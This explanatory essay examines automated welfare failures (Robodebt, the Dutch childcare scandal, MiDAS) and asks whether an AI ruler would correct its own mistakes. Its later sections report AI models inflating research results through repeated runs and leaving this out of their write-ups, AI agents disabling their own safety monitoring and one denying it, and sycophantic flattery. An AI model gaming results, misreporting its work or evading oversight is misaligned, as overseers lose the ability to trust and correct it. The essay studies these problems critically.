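Colleen Taylor, who checked cases for the department, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process was missing information it needed. In January 2017, when newspapers were already reporting many complaints, she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The minister, Alan Tudge, made some practical improvements, but he also used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. By July he knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families partly blamed the scheme. Whiteford also gave a warning that year. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

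The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, had perhaps the best chance to end the scheme early. But social services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from his office, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating lawfully, and ministers cited his report against their critics. The Department of Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC to examine the scheme. The inquiry concluded that Campbell stopped PwC from delivering its nearly finished report because its criticisms would have been damaging.

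People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaged income was not enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish its first-stage rulings, but an appeal to the second stage would have made the case public, as The Canberra Times explains. By not appealing its losses, the department kept most people from learning how often it lost. The official in charge of appeals later admitted that she had never read the March ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In 2021 a Federal Court judge, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding such rulings or challenging them in court.

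The scheme's own figures looked good. In January 2017 the government said it had recovered $300 million in six months. The department reported that about 80 per cent of its letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent the error rate. The true error rate was probably much higher, because the 80 per cent included false debts that people could not disprove. By September 2019 the government had spent $606 million on the scheme and recovered $785 million, an apparent profit of $179 million.

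A court case ended the practice. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded Amato's case and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

### Settlements and inquiries up to 2026

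In May 2020 the government promised to repay 470,000 debts in full. The next year the Federal Court approved a settlement worth about $1.8 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. After a change of government at the 2022 election, the new prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry.

The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had misled the cabinet and the Ombudsman. She also found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed his colleagues to be misled. The institutions that should have checked the scheme had done little to hinder it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing important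 tribunal rulings, opening the software's rules to independent experts, and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. In March 2026 it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading social services staff who were helping to prepare the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. Neither former official will face prosecution as a result, because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal court.

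The evidence of misconduct also led victims to seek more money. In June 2026 a court approved a payout that SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) describes as a record. It brought the scheme's cost to the government above $2.4 billion, leaving a loss many times larger than the apparent profit of 2019. About 125,000 people will receive tax-free compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

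Reform of automated decisions has been slower. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to govern them. But Australians now seem quicker to object. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that in November the government paused a series of tax office letters to employers about unpaid pension contributions after critics likened them to Robodebt. The tax office responded by citing the $2.2 billion it had collected. That doesn't answer the criticism, since Robodebt also collected a lot of money, but the letters may still have been correct.

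### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the worst harm came from a rule that let the tax office reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit if the parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, with the state paying €10,000 and the parents expected to pay €2,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €1,500, the tax office could demand back the entire €10,000 instead of the missing €500. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates these demands from 2004 to 2019 and reports that some resulted from the smallest mistakes.

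From 2013 the tax office used software to choose which claims to examine. The software scored each claim's risk based on patterns in earlier claims, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the highest-scoring claims themselves, but could not see why the software had picked them. Officials also treated dual nationality as suspicious, according to NL Times (2020).

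The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as penalties mounted, and the authorities took their two daughters into care (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024). Courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the scandal, though the debts may not have been the reason in every case.

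In 2017 a tax office lawyer warned in a memo that the office had treated parents unlawfully, and the national ombudsman publicly criticised its methods. Managers ignored the memo, but journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and stayed in office.

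NL Times (2026) reported in June that about 20,000 parents may have received compensation to which they were not entitled. Officials had assumed that their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had not received a letter. The ministry said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. This mistake was much less cruel than the original one, but it also came from officials applying a general assumption to thousands of cases without checking each.

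### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency was short of money after the recession, and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS compared what claimants said with what employers reported, and sometimes spread a worker's pay over weeks they had not worked, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could lead to a demand for $5,000 plus interest.

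MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applied to decisions made by the computer. A fuller review in 2017 overturned 85 per cent of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of those that involved a person. If the two sets of cases were similar, human involvement roughly halved the error rate but left it far too high for accusations of fraud.

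Few victims could use their right to appeal. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time. A manager who saw only the number of appeals might have thought that most people accepted the findings.

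Claimants went to court in 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own. The state then resisted compensation claims for seven years. Michigan Public (2022) reports that it settled for $20 million in October 2022, after the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled for the claimants. Shared among 20,000 people, that would be $1,000 each before legal costs, and some people the system had wrongly accused were not eligible.

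### Who forced each correction

The table shows when each step towards correction happened and who brought it about.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | July 2015 | 2004 | October 2013 |
| Early warning | Late 2014, from government lawyers | 2017, from a tax office lawyer and the ombudsman | 2015, from claimants who sued |
| End of the main error | November 2019, through a Federal Court case | October 2019, through a Council of State ruling | August 2015, by the agency after claimants sued |
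| Official admission | November 2019, in the same court case | January 2021, when the government resigned after a parliamentary report | December 2016, when the state published its review |
| Compensation | Refunds from 2020, then court settlements in 2021 and 2026 | Continuing in 2026, under pressure from parliament | Settlement in 2022, after a state Supreme Court ruling |
| First harm to end | 4 years 4 months | About 15 years | 1 year 10 months |

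How long correction took depends on whether it means ending new errors or compensating the victims. MiDAS was the quickest of the three to stop making new errors, but its victims waited about nine years from the first false accusations for a settlement. The agency's decision to stop accusing other people in 2015 did little to help someone who had lost a home in 2014.

In Australia the mistake was easy to notice, and government lawyers raised it before the scheme began, but it took almost five years for anyone with authority to admit it. The delay in the Netherlands was partly of the same kind, but the courts there had approved the harsh reading of the law, so officials could reasonably have thought it correct for much of the period.

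Courts ended the Australian and Dutch errors, and lawsuits preceded the change in Michigan. Elections did less to correct the errors. Australian voters re-elected the government responsible for Robodebt twice, in 2016 and 2019, and Dutch voters kept Rutte. The power to remove a government still mattered in 2022, when a new Australian government, which had no reason to protect its opponents, set up the inquiry that exposed them. It probably also mattered that Australian ministers expected to obey the Federal Court. Tribunal rulings had bound them only in individual cases, and they had easily lost those cases without changing the policy.

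### Were the politicians to blame rather than the software?

A supporter of machine administration can reply that people caused these failures, and much of the evidence supports this. The Australian software did what officials designed it to do. Officials knew that averages usually gave the wrong answer, left averaging out of the cabinet proposal and deceived the Ombudsman. According to the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Royal Commission also found that Christian Porter, social services minister in early 2017, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held about the scheme. In the scheme's first year, staff were applying the method by hand.

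The case for blaming people is even stronger in the Netherlands. In *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a House of Representatives inquiry held the cabinet, parliament and the courts responsible. Some of the faulty laws had existed for almost two decades, and savings targets gave agencies a reason to look for fraud where there was none. The inquiry also criticised the data systems, because officials shared unsubstantiated risk scores and violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. But even with perfectly accurate risk scores, some parents who had made small mistakes would still have faced officials with orders to reclaim everything.

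Modern AI could have caught some of the errors. It could have read an employer's letter and seen that a job had ended in December, asked the claimant when two records disagreed, or read every tribunal ruling and alerted the department that they reached similar conclusions. In Michigan, where much of the trouble came from bad matching and missed messages, a better system might have prevented most of the false accusations.

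AI is less likely to have saved the victims of Robodebt once the scheme was running. The department's own staff had already given it a figure of 95 per cent, and it would have gained little from getting the same figure faster. If Campbell could stop consultants from delivering a critical report, she could have told an AI system not to write one. An AI that reported directly to parliament or the courts might have made a difference, but ministers who wanted the savings would have had little reason to set one up.

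Putting a person back into the process was not enough either. In February 2017 Tudge required a manual step before the system calculated a debt from an average, yet the unlawful debts continued for almost three more years. The official at that step could check whether the department had followed its procedure, but the procedure itself was wrong.

### The same kinds of error without software

Human officials have made similar mistakes and taken just as long to correct them. In Britain, people who had come from the Caribbean before 1973 generally had a legal right to stay, but many had no papers to prove it. During the 2010s officials handled their cases one by one and often demanded documents for every year the person had lived in the country. Some people lost jobs, homes or medical care, and the government wrongly detained or deported others. Campaigners warned of the problem in 2014, but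 the government did not apologise until April 2018, after months of newspaper reports about what became known as the Windrush scandal. The government began a compensation scheme the following year.

Individuals bore the burden of proof, as in Robodebt, and the error lasted about as long. So errors can be slow to correct even when no software is involved. The speed of correction seems to depend more on whether those in charge want to hear about the error, and whether the people it harms have the money and documents to contest it.

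Human leaders can also make a single choice that goes wrong on a huge scale. During the pandemic, the same Michigan agency that had used MiDAS decided to pay claims quickly and accept the risk of overpaying. It overpaid by an estimated $3.9 billion, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). The agency's leaders presented the choice to the governor's office in April 2020, and the auditor reported on the result 19 months later. Unlike the accusations by MiDAS, the mistake mostly cost the state money, and many people who badly needed their benefits got them sooner.

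Mistakes by individual caseworkers are easier to find because a manager can compare one official's decisions with another's. Caseworkers can also notice problems themselves, as Taylor did with Robodebt because she was handling cases. Full automation removes both checks and lets an agency pursue far more people with the same staff. At its peak, Robodebt produced about as many notices in a week as the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year. At that pace, and with the same error rate, an automated system would do as much harm in one week as a manual one did in about 52. Robodebt lasted 52 months, so the department would have had to stop it after about one month to keep the harm to what manual errors would have caused over the whole period.

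## Whether a machine ruler would learn of its own mistakes

Government lawyers questioned Robodebt before it began, but it ran for more than four years because the people in charge had reasons not to listen. A machine ruler might not have such reasons. If it reversed its own mistakes as quickly as courts, voters and newspapers force human governments to reverse theirs, people would lose much less by giving up the power to remove it. Much of the factual dispute about machine rule is about whether it would correct itself that quickly.

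### The case for a ruler that corrects itself

In the worst failures of human government, somebody usually knew about the mistake. Peng Dehuai's warning to Mao and the warnings about Robodebt failed because acting on them would have embarrassed someone powerful.

An AI system has no career to protect, unless its training has given it something similar, so it might act on complaints, failed trials and reports from its own AI critics that a minister would ignore.

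An AI ruler might be better than a human dictator at keeping a promise not to punish its critics. Stalin valued the frankness of his chief planner, Nikolai Voznesensky, but the regime later executed him. Any human dictator who invites criticism may change his mind or die, and his critics know this. An AI whose goals stayed the same could protect its critics for decades, and people might eventually trust it to continue.

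AI could also estimate what people think about measures they never vote on. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies "digital twins", language models that predict an individual citizen's political preferences, and finds that they can recover more information about what citizens want. But the predictions were more accurate for young, liberal or college-educated people. A housing ministry that relied on them would judge a graduate's views more accurately than those of an elderly tenant who left school at fifteen. The paper also warns that people may stop trying to understand political questions once a twin answers for them, and that a government could use the twins to monitor or influence the people they represent.

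### Replacing disloyal officials

Human autocrats hope AI will solve a related problem. They need generals and officials, but a general able enough to win a war could also lead a coup. Autocrats have therefore tended to promote loyal people over capable ones, and have governed worse as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an essay he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs* on two ways AI might remove this trade-off.

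An autocrat could use AI to watch officials more closely. In China, a system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. An autocrat could also replace officials with AI. Russia's digital minister has said AI could do the work of half the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. An AI official with no ambitions might pass on bad news that a frightened human would hide.

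Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that this would make an autocrat secure. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. The engineers would decide which warnings reached him, and could delay an alert by a few hours during a coup. Gunitsky and Schneier compare them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who eventually auctioned the throne. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from foreign companies. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

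If engineers can alter a machine ruler, they have the final say over the country, though nobody elected them. If they can't, nobody can repair a fault in the way it judges its own results. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects AI systems to run themselves soon. A ruler that ran itself would no longer depend on engineers, who may be the only people able to fix it.

Zero Trust also shows that finding a problem may be easier than correcting it. According to Gunitsky, the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. They began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

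Disloyal officials sometimes protect the public, too. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Maria Nagawa argues that bureaucrats who stall, leak or refuse to cooperate have long helped defend democracy, and that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root them out. Colleen Taylor warned the head of her department about Robodebt. An AI system in her job would have done the same only if somebody had designed or trained it to object.

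### People who hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public to avoid the consequences of being honest. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that surveillance encourages it. People who fear the system pretend to be content, and the ruler mistakes their obedience for support.

Kuran used this idea to explain why revolutions surprise even the rebels. Suppose ten tenants all hate a new housing rule. The first will complain whatever the others do. The second and third will each join once two people have complained, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first tenant complains, because nobody is willing to be second. Then a rent rise makes the second tenant slightly angrier, and she is now willing to complain once one other person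 has. She joins the first, the third joins them, and soon all ten are complaining. Before the rent rise, a ruler who counted complaints would have seen only one unhappy tenant in ten.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, disputed Harari's suggestion that AI could give autocracies the advantage over democracies. They argued that officials will distort figures their careers depend on, and that AI trained on those figures will learn the distortion. AI systems can also reinforce their own biases, and an autocracy has few open critics to point this out. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, admitted that these were claims about what was plausible, and described work by the political scientist Eddie Yang that tested a similar argument.

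In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang scored ten million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo with a model that a Chinese company had built to detect politically sensitive posts. Yang reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. People who censor themselves leave few examples of what they would otherwise say for a model to train on. Training the model on more posts of the same kind made almost no difference, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved it significantly.

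An autocracy's AI may therefore depend on people elsewhere being free to speak. A machine that ruled every country would have no free country left to learn from. According to Yang, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, censorship and propaganda in autocracies also change the text on which companies in democracies train their models. Even a ruler built in a free country might therefore learn some views that people had only pretended to hold.

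Yang's experiment measured how well AI found forbidden posts, which is very different from how well a government sets its policies. Supporters of machine rule can best reply that a benevolent machine would not punish anyone for speaking, so people would have less to hide. That would help a great deal, but people also hide things from a kind ruler if they depend on it for money. The tenant who sleeps at her sister's three nights a week might keep quiet because the truth could reduce her benefit. More capable AI could check what she says against other records, but bank statements contain little evidence of whether she thinks the rule is fair.

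During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's government had abundant data but still seems to have needed open protest before it changed course. For nearly three years officials enforced strict lockdowns, using a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red code. In 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November people demonstrated in many cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its largest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. The protests were not the only cause, because the lockdowns were also damaging the economy. The authorities later detained some of the protesters.

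A ruler can also survive for a long time without knowing what people think. Another of Farrell's readers objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially reliable information about public opinion. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects ignorance to bring a regime down, but it gives the public more reason to worry, because a ruler that can survive this way has less need to find out what they want.

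### Policies that change people's behaviour

Even accurate data can mislead a ruler, because people respond to a new policy by changing what they do. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a statistical pattern found under one policy may disappear under another, a point now known as the Lucas critique. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, studies the equivalent problem for AI, where a prediction influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.

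Suppose tenants pay £800 a month in rent and receive £600 in housing benefit, which leaves them £200 to find. An AI system has the goal of halving this to £100. Rents have been steady, so it predicts that they will stay at £800 and raises the benefit to £700. But landlords realise that tenants can now afford more, and put up the rent. Every year the system sets the benefit £100 below the latest rents. The table compares what happens if landlords raise rents by half of each increase in the benefit and if they raise them by all of it.

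| Year | Benefit (landlords take half) | Rent | Tenant pays | Benefit (landlords take all) | Rent | Tenant pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £600 | £800 | £200 | £600 | £800 | £200 |
| 1 | £700 | £850 | £150 | £700 | £900 | £200 |
| 2 | £750 | £875 | £125 | £800 | £1,000 | £200 |
| 3 | £775 | £887.50 | £112.50 | £900 | £1,100 | £200 |
| Long run | £800 | £900 | £100 | Rises without limit | Rises without limit | £200 |

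If landlords take all of the increase, the system never gets closer to its goal, and somebody would soon notice the rising cost. If they take half, the mistake is harder to see. The system reaches its goal, and its forecast of the rent is exactly right once the benefit is £800. But the state is paying £200 more a month for each tenant, and half of that goes to landlords. The state might have done more good by spending the same money on building flats.

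Perdomo and colleagues call a policy stable if it is the best response to the data people produce while living under it, and optimal if no other policy would do better once people had adjusted to it. A system that keeps retraining on new data will settle on a stable policy if people don't react too strongly to each change and certain other conditions hold, but that policy may not be optimal.

Better AI would remove much of this obstacle. A capable system would expect landlords to react, and could vary the benefit between districts to measure how much. It would still have to guess how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried nationally. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people also learn to avoid giving the signals a government relies on, for example by wearing masks, using code words or moving to private chats. Tenants and landlords with good AI advisers could learn to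 anticipate the ruler's formula about as fast as the ruler improved it.

### Critics that share blind spots

A machine ruler could have thousands of AI critics look for serious mistakes, but most of their alarms would be false. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a government searching a million people for ten real threats. A system that is 99 per cent accurate would find nearly all ten but would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. They consider such false alarms a permanent limit on predictive policing. False alarms would matter much less to a ruler looking for ten important complaints among a million, because an AI system could quickly reread the 10,000 flagged complaints without harming anyone.

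Missed mistakes are the greater danger, since critics built in similar ways tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of a government's mistakes are invisible to every critic, and that each critic independently misses 5 per cent of the rest. Then

share of mistakes that all critics miss = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05ⁿ

where n is the number of critics. One critic misses 9.8 per cent of the mistakes and two miss 5.2 per cent, but a thousand critics would still miss 5 per cent.

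*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that different AI models can make many of the same mistakes. It reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. On about 14 per cent of all the questions, the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right. The researchers knew this because they had an answer key. A ruler that polled its critics about a housing policy would have no answer key, so on questions like these it would follow the majority and ignore the critic that was right.

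*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller study, tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, they tended to be highly confident in it. The sample was so small that chance could explain some of the overlap, but the finding is a reason not to treat agreement between companies' models as proof that an answer is correct.

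It can also be hard to tell whether two critics are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared more than 350 models, found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

If more accurate models continue to make more similar errors, a better AI ruler will make fewer mistakes, but the AI models that check its decisions may miss a larger share of those that remain. Training these models on different data or by different methods could help. People could also help, because although they make many mistakes, they learn about a housing policy by living under it.

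### How AI systems report on their own work

A machine ruler would often have to judge whether its own policies had worked. AI systems faced a similar task when the research group Epoch AI asked them to invent a new way of training AI models and write up the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to try to match the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a recent method neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of that improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, while Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

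Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Records of their reasoning show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

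A government could fool itself in the same way. If it tests 20 useless policies, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one will look successful is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Someone who saw only that policy's results would think it worked.

Newer models had the same fault. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human researchers' method in training, got the highest score with a partial version of it, but its write-up didn't mention the source. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them then denied having done so.

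AI systems also have trouble abandoning an approach that isn't working. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both papers. One recurring fault was that the agents were bad at abandoning dead ends. Two projects are a very small sample, though a second model showed the same faults. In government, this fault would delay the correction of mistakes.

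Some failures of self-correction seem to come from habit more than lack of ability. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in a user's question or in a model's own half-finished answer. The 14 models tested were all of an older and simpler kind. When an error they could fix in the user's question appeared in their own answer, they failed to fix it about 64 per cent of the time. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Tsui suspects that the models had seen too few examples of people correcting themselves, and that training which rewards correct final answers teaches models to do so. Companies train newer models this way, so those models are probably better at correcting themselves.

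Flattery may be harder to correct, because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and were more willing to use the model again. A ruler that learned from public approval might find that a comforting account of the housing shortage wins as much approval as ending it. Its AI critics could also become flatterers if it kept the ones it agreed with.

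### Noticing, admitting and being made to stop

A ruler that notices a mistake may still refuse to admit it, and somebody else may then be able to force a reversal. All figures in the table are invented. The human government notices 70 of its 100 mistakes and willingly corrects 30 per cent of those. Courts, voters and the press then force it to reverse 60 per cent of the rest. The machine ruler notices 90 and willingly corrects half, but nobody can force it to do anything. The last two columns show different improvements to the machine.

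| Out of 100 mistakes | Human government | Machine ruler | Machine that notices everything | Machine that corrects 90% of what it notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 70 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Corrected willingly | 21 | 45 | 50 | 81 |
| Reversed under pressure | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total corrected | 50 | 45 | 50 | 81 |

Perfect detection would only let the machine match the human government, whereas a greater readiness to admit mistakes would make it do far better. Better AI will certainly notice more of its mistakes, but whether it reports more of them depends on how its makers train it. Epoch's two models did not report a problem they had already recognised. Owen and Bye discovered this because they could read the records of the models' reasoning and check the results themselves.

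OpenAI's experience with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows all three steps. The update made the chatbot flatter users excessively. It had done well in automated tests and a trial with users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company was able to do this because it still had the previous version, and it had good reason to because its customers could switch to a competitor. People under a machine ruler could also complain, but they could not switch to a competitor or restore the previous government.

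A second AI system might supply the outside pressure if it had the power to suspend any policy that was doing too much harm. If the ruler could switch the second system off, the ruler would still only be correcting itself. Otherwise, the two systems would share final authority, much as a parliament and a court do. That would be safer than rule by a single machine, but both systems might have the same blind spots, and people would have no remedy when both were wrong about what counts as harm.

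A supporter could instead propose a ruler that would give up power if enough people asked it to. If it kept its word, people could correct even its mistakes about goals, because they would not have to convince it that it was wrong. But nobody could make it keep its word. The Australian government stopped raising debts from averages alone when it was about to lose in court, whereas a machine ruler in the same position would stop only if it was already willing to.
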